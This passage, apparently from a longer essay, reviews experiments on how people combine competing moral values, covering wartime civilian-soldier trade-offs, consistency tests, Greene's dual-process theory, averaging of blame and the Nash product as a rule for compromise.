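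Seventy-one per cent of participants chose at least once to kill some but not all of the civilians. Few of these choices look accidental, because 85 per cent of the people who compromised under a given description did so three or more times.

A weighted sum of lives can't explain these compromises. Suppose a participant gives each civilian's life a weight of 0.6 and each soldier's life a weight of 0.4. Killing a civilian is then worthwhile if it saves more than 1.5 soldiers. She should kill all the civilians when the ratio of soldiers saved to civilians killed is above 1.5 and none when it is below, and a compromise can never be better than both extremes. People who compromise must be following some other rule, such as giving each further life in a group a little less weight as more of that group survive.

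Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the participants' average answers. With one parameter rounded, it is:

Rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

Here w is the weight on civilians. The table gives the fitted weights and the formula's recommendation when 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians are at risk.

| Who was willing | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
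|---|---|---|---|
| Only the civilians | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither group | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Only the soldiers | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

This formula lies between adding and multiplying. When we add lives, each extra life counts the same. When we multiply, doubling the number of survivors in a group halves the value of saving one more of them. With square roots, doubling the number reduces that value to about 71 per cent of what it was.

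The weight on a civilian's life also changed a lot depending on consent, which is the kind of interaction Kagan warned about. If the woman's values work similarly, she can't use the same 0.4 weight for duty to kin in every decision.

These weights describe an average, not any particular person. If half the participants had always spared every civilian and the other half had always saved every soldier, their average answer would have looked like a compromise that none of them chose. To learn how individuals decide, we have to look at each person's series of choices.

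### Testing whether choices fit together

Economists test for this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks one outcome at least as high as another, her choices must not also show that she ranks the second above the first.

Two of the 21 versions show how a participant's choices can contradict each other. In one, she can save either 5 million soldiers and no civilians, or 2 million of each. If she saves the 5 million soldiers, she must rank that at least as high as saving 2 million of each, and therefore above saving 2 million civilians alone. In the other, she can save either 2 million civilians or 6 million soldiers. If she saves the civilians, she must rank that at least as high as saving 6 million soldiers, and therefore above saving 5 million. No formula that favours saving more lives can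 produce both choices.

A participant could make up to 152 such violations under each description. Simulated participants who chose at random typically made 61. Simulated participants who responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian as the real participants did on average, but made each choice independently, typically made 45. When neither group was willing, 71 per cent of the real participants made no violations.

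The people who compromised provide the best test of consistency, because anyone who always spares every civilian is automatically consistent. Of those who compromised under this description, 59 per cent had no consistency violations and 92 per cent had seven or fewer. They did better than simulated people who were consistent apart from one random slip, of whom 39 per cent had no violations.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a "moral trade-off system" with three parts. One part weighs the conflicting values and ranks every outcome the person can conceive of, another works out which outcomes are available, and the third picks the highest-ranked of those. They think all this happens unconsciously, because checking each new choice against the earlier ones would mean remembering up to 435 comparisons. If they are right, at least this part of moral psychology is less of a kludge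 than Stich suspects.

But a participant could also pass the test without weighing anything, by following a much simpler rule. She could always pick the middle option on the list or, when there are two middle options, the one that saves more soldiers. In these 21 versions, her choices would exactly match those of someone who multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved and breaks ties in favour of soldiers, so she would commit no violations.

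This rule can't explain all the results. Participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and 78 per cent gave different answers when the description changed. These changes mostly made moral sense. Among participants who didn't give the same extreme answer every time, 62 per cent never shifted harm towards the unwilling, as they would have by sparing more civilians who supported the war than civilians who opposed it. Many participants therefore probably weighed the lives at stake. But consistency over about 15 minutes doesn't show that they would give the same answers a year later, or that they weigh other values in the same way.

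### Greene's reply

Joshua Greene suggested that people inherit an alarm reaction to close-up violence. In a paper with Fiery Cushman, he added that this alarm might produce an absolute demand, which the mind can't weigh against anything else. The two called this idea speculative and asked for a test. If they were right, killing even a few civilians should set off the alarm, so a compromise should never feel right. Guzmán and colleagues interpreted their own results as refuting this.

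In a 2023 letter, Greene replied that his theory allows for compromise judgements. In support, he cited an experiment from *Integrative Moral Judgment* (Shenhav and Greene, 2014) with 35 people in a brain scanner. It used 48 dilemmas in which participants could save more lives by actively harming someone. For each one, they answered one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable.

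The researchers then predicted each person's moral ratings from other people's answers to the first two questions. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the option that saved more lives became 0.60 points more acceptable for each extra point it scored on results, and 0.30 points less acceptable for each extra point of bad feeling. Bad feeling therefore counted against an option without ruling it out. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, was more active when people made an overall moral judgement than when they assessed only results or only feelings. People with damage to this region make more utilitarian judgements, but earlier studies had not settled whether the region produces the aversion to harm or weighs it.

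Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, object that this experiment offered only extreme options. They say that its model doesn't predict how many civilians a person would agree to kill, and has no mechanism to keep a series of compromises consistent. Their objection holds if people add up results and bad feelings with fixed weights and each death contributes the same amount. People would then switch from one extreme to the other, just like someone using a weighted sum of lives. To produce compromises, Greene would need to add something to the model, such as bad feeling that grows faster with each further death.

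Greene could add this without giving up the view that emotion and reasoning both contribute to moral judgements. The results count against the idea of an alarm that nothing can outweigh, but they don't show where the weighed values come from. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on a different critic, he accepts that his theory "needs revision" but still thinks that studies of people with brain damage support two distinct processes.

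### Adding blame or averaging it

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Norman Anderson began studying how people combine several pieces of information into one judgement. In such experiments, people might rate how much someone is to blame while the researcher varies how bad her intention was and how much damage she did. Anderson gave each piece of information a value and a weight, and asked whether people add the weighted values or average them.

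Adding and averaging are hard to tell apart if every story mentions both intention and damage, because averaging then divides every total by the same number. This changes the scale of people's judgments but not the pattern. To distinguish the two rules, researchers have to vary how much information people receive.

Suppose a serious offence has a badness of 9 and a minor one a badness of 3, and both have the same weight. Someone who adds these values will blame a man more for committing both offences than for the serious one alone, because the total rises from 9 to 12. Someone who averages them will blame him less, because the average falls from 9 to 6.

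In 1965 Anderson found the second pattern in judgements of how likeable a person is. Participants liked somebody with two very good traits more than somebody who had two very good traits and two mildly good ones. But they also liked a person with four very good traits more than a person with two, although a plain average would be the same for both. Anderson explained this by supposing that people start with an initial impression and include it in the average. If the initial impression in our example is 0 and has the same weight as an offence, blame works out as follows:

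One serious offence = (0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4.5  
One serious and one minor offence = (0 + 9 + 3) ÷ 3 = 4  
Two serious offences = (0 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6

A second serious offence now increases the blame, while a minor one still reduces it.

Researchers can also leave one kind of information out of a story. Suppose the badness of an intention rises from 3 to 9. Someone who adds will assign 6 more points of blame, whatever else the story contains. Someone who averages will assign 3 more if the story mentions only the intention, but only 2 more if it also mentions the damage. In 1977 the psychologist Colleen Surber applied Anderson's approach to moral judgements by children and adults, and concluded that they average intentions and consequences.

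The test with the minor offence is especially useful because it depends only on which person gets more blame. Researchers who compare the exact sizes of ratings have to assume that each step on the scale represents the same difference in blame. If people's ratings instead followed the logarithm of the blame they felt, multiplying would look like adding.

People may average without believing that they should. Few would agree, on reflection, that a murderer deserves less blame because he also once stole a pencil, as averaging his offenses would imply. Ranking populations by average welfare has a similar fault, since it makes A+ worse than A just because A+ adds people whose lives are good but less good than the others'. The woman avoids this problem with her legacy as long as she scores every option on the same three values, because adding and averaging then rank the options the same way. But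 if she listed every reason for helping her relatives and averaged their strengths, each weak reason would make the case look weaker.

### Choosing the best compromise for three groups

Guzmán and Anderson inferred people's rules from their judgements in experiments. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) directly compared two rules. One adds the benefits to each group, and the other, the Nash product, multiplies them.

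Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and had to choose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one example, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while the second cuts it by $51 for everybody. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal is worse under both rules.

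Most participants also saw charts, because the numbers were hard to take in. One kind showed each proposal's sum as an area, and another showed its product as the volume of a box. Each condition had 102 American adults. The table shows their choices in scenarios where each benefit was 1, 51 or 101.

| Charts | Rules disagree: chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose neither | Rules agree: chose the shared option |
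|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 | 26 | 25 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume | 145 of 216 | 38 | 33 | 85 of 132 |
| Both | 158 of 216 | 24 | 34 | 100 of 132 |
| None | 116 of 216 | 37 | 63 | 56 of 132 |

The product won clearly in every condition. The charts don't seem to have caused this by making the product's options look bigger, because its lead was largest when people saw only the area chart, which displays the sum. In the control (last column), people without a chart picked the option favoured by both rules only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Many of them probably didn't follow the numbers, so the conditions with charts are better evidence.

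Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. They tried penalties from zero up to the point where only equality mattered. Wherever this rule and the product favoured different proposals, people preferred the one favoured by the product. They also preferred it to the proposal favoured by a rule based only on the worst-off group. But at two sizes of penalty, the inequality rule and the product always favoured the same proposal, so these scenarios couldn't distinguish between them.

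The example above doesn't distinguish between them either. If we take each proposal's average benefit and subtract slightly more than a quarter of the average gap between groups, $51 for everyone wins. It also wins, 21.4 to 21.1, if we add the square roots of the benefits, as in the formula that fitted the war dilemma. So the experiment is good evidence that people don't simply add the benefits, but weaker evidence that they multiply them. The wording may also have mattered, because people asked for the "best compromise" may look for an option that gives everybody something. They might have chosen differently if asked for the best decision.

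The two rules rarely give different results. They selected different proposals in only 162 (0.8 per cent) of the 19,657 possible scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. When Moore and colleagues drew whole numbers at random from 1 to 101, the results differed in about 17 per cent of scenarios. The researchers also applied the rules to existing collections of moral judgements. In Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action, such as lying to protect a friend, the results differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5 per cent). In data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare, they differed in 0.7 per cent. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough because they depend heavily on how one turns a judgement into numbers.

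For many decisions, then, the choice between adding and multiplying won't matter, but it does for the legacy because two of the woman's three options score as low as possible on one of her values.

### From groups to one mind

Moore and colleagues studied Americans dividing benefits between groups of people. They note that the same mathematics applies to someone who wants a burger and worries about animal welfare, but that its assumptions may not hold in that case. Unlike a person's neglected value, a group that gets almost nothing can complain of unfairness. People might therefore multiply when they divide benefits between groups and add when they weigh their own values.

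*Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to examining conflicts within one person. In the experiment, 75 British students made 160 quick choices between items from two of the five moral foundations, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish. Students chose the item about care 70 per cent of the time, fairness 57 per cent, loyalty 46 per cent, purity 39 per cent and authority 37 per cent.

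These percentages show only how often the students chose each value. They aren't weights, because without intermediate options we can't tell how much loyalty a student would give up for a certain amount of care. The students' choices also only moderately matched their answers to a standard questionnaire. On average, the two methods ranked about three out of four pairs of foundations in the same order. So the importance the woman gives to each value may depend on whether she rates her values separately or has to choose between them, even before she chooses a formula.

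### Can an intuition settle how intuitions count?

Moore and colleagues point out that philosophers often defend a rule for combining values by giving examples where its result seems right. Mathematicians also rely partly on intuition when choosing axioms. A survey replaces one expert's intuition with the intuitions of many people, but it still uses intuitions about rules to decide how intuitions should count.

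This can easily become circular. Suppose the woman chooses the geometric mean because splitting the legacy feels right, and then splits the legacy because splitting has the highest geometric mean. She has gained no reason that she didn't already have. If she had felt that everything should go to the strangers, she could have chosen a weighted average with a low enough weight on kin to get that result.

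Her liking for a compromise may not be a moral intuition. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, and half chose each. When they added a third, much more expensive camera for another group, 57 per cent chose the one that was now in the middle. People's preferences depended on what else was for sale, even though the choice wasn't a moral one. The woman might also like the split just because it comes between two extremes.

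Guzmán and colleagues suggest that natural selection favoured people who could compromise, because in many of our ancestors' dilemmas a compromise served them better than an extreme choice. If so, compromises might feel right to us whether or not they are right, and a debunking argument applies to this feeling as much as to the sense of duty to kin. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, discuss Greene's related claim that we should trust consequentialist judgements more than deontological ones when a moral problem is unfamiliar. Deciding how many civilians to bomb must have been unfamiliar to most of the participants, so Greene could accept that they compromised and still think the compromise was wrong.

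The woman also faces a regress. If she feels drawn to both adding and multiplying, she needs a rule for combining those rules. She could take a vote and let the most popular rule win, but that is itself a way of aggregating opinions, which she would also have to justify.

Even so, some circularity seems unavoidable. Nelson Goodman accepted it in logic, and any argument for multiplying must also start from premises that somebody finds plausible. If we rejected every rule that rests on an intuition, we would have no rules left, not even the rule of trusting only one's strongest intuition.

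The circularity is also less of a problem if the woman chooses her rule by thinking about other cases. She could ask herself how strangers should divide $100 or who should get a hat, then apply the rule she settles on to her legacy even if she dislikes the result. She could also consider general properties, such as whether changing a unit can reverse the verdict. These judgements can conflict. For example, a preference for tossing a coin for the hat conflicts with the independence axiom. She would then have to give something up, so her intuitions wouldn't automatically confirm the rule she started with.

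She could repeat the war experiment on herself by varying the size of the legacy and how much good each dollar would do for strangers. As long as her choices didn't contradict each other, she could work out a formula that fit them all. She might then discover that she was valuing a stranger's life at a thousandth of her cousin's, and decide that she didn't want to follow that formula.

How much this evidence can justify depends on what she wants from a formula. If she wants a compromise between people, the rules they find acceptable matter directly, although she should ask her relatives and the strangers rather than a sample of Americans. If she is trading off her own values, her choices are evidence of how much she cares about each of them. But if she wants to estimate a moral fact, she needs the rule whose answers come closest to the truth. The popularity of the Nash product is evidence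 that it is the right rule only if people's feelings about rules are reliable, which no experiment has tested.
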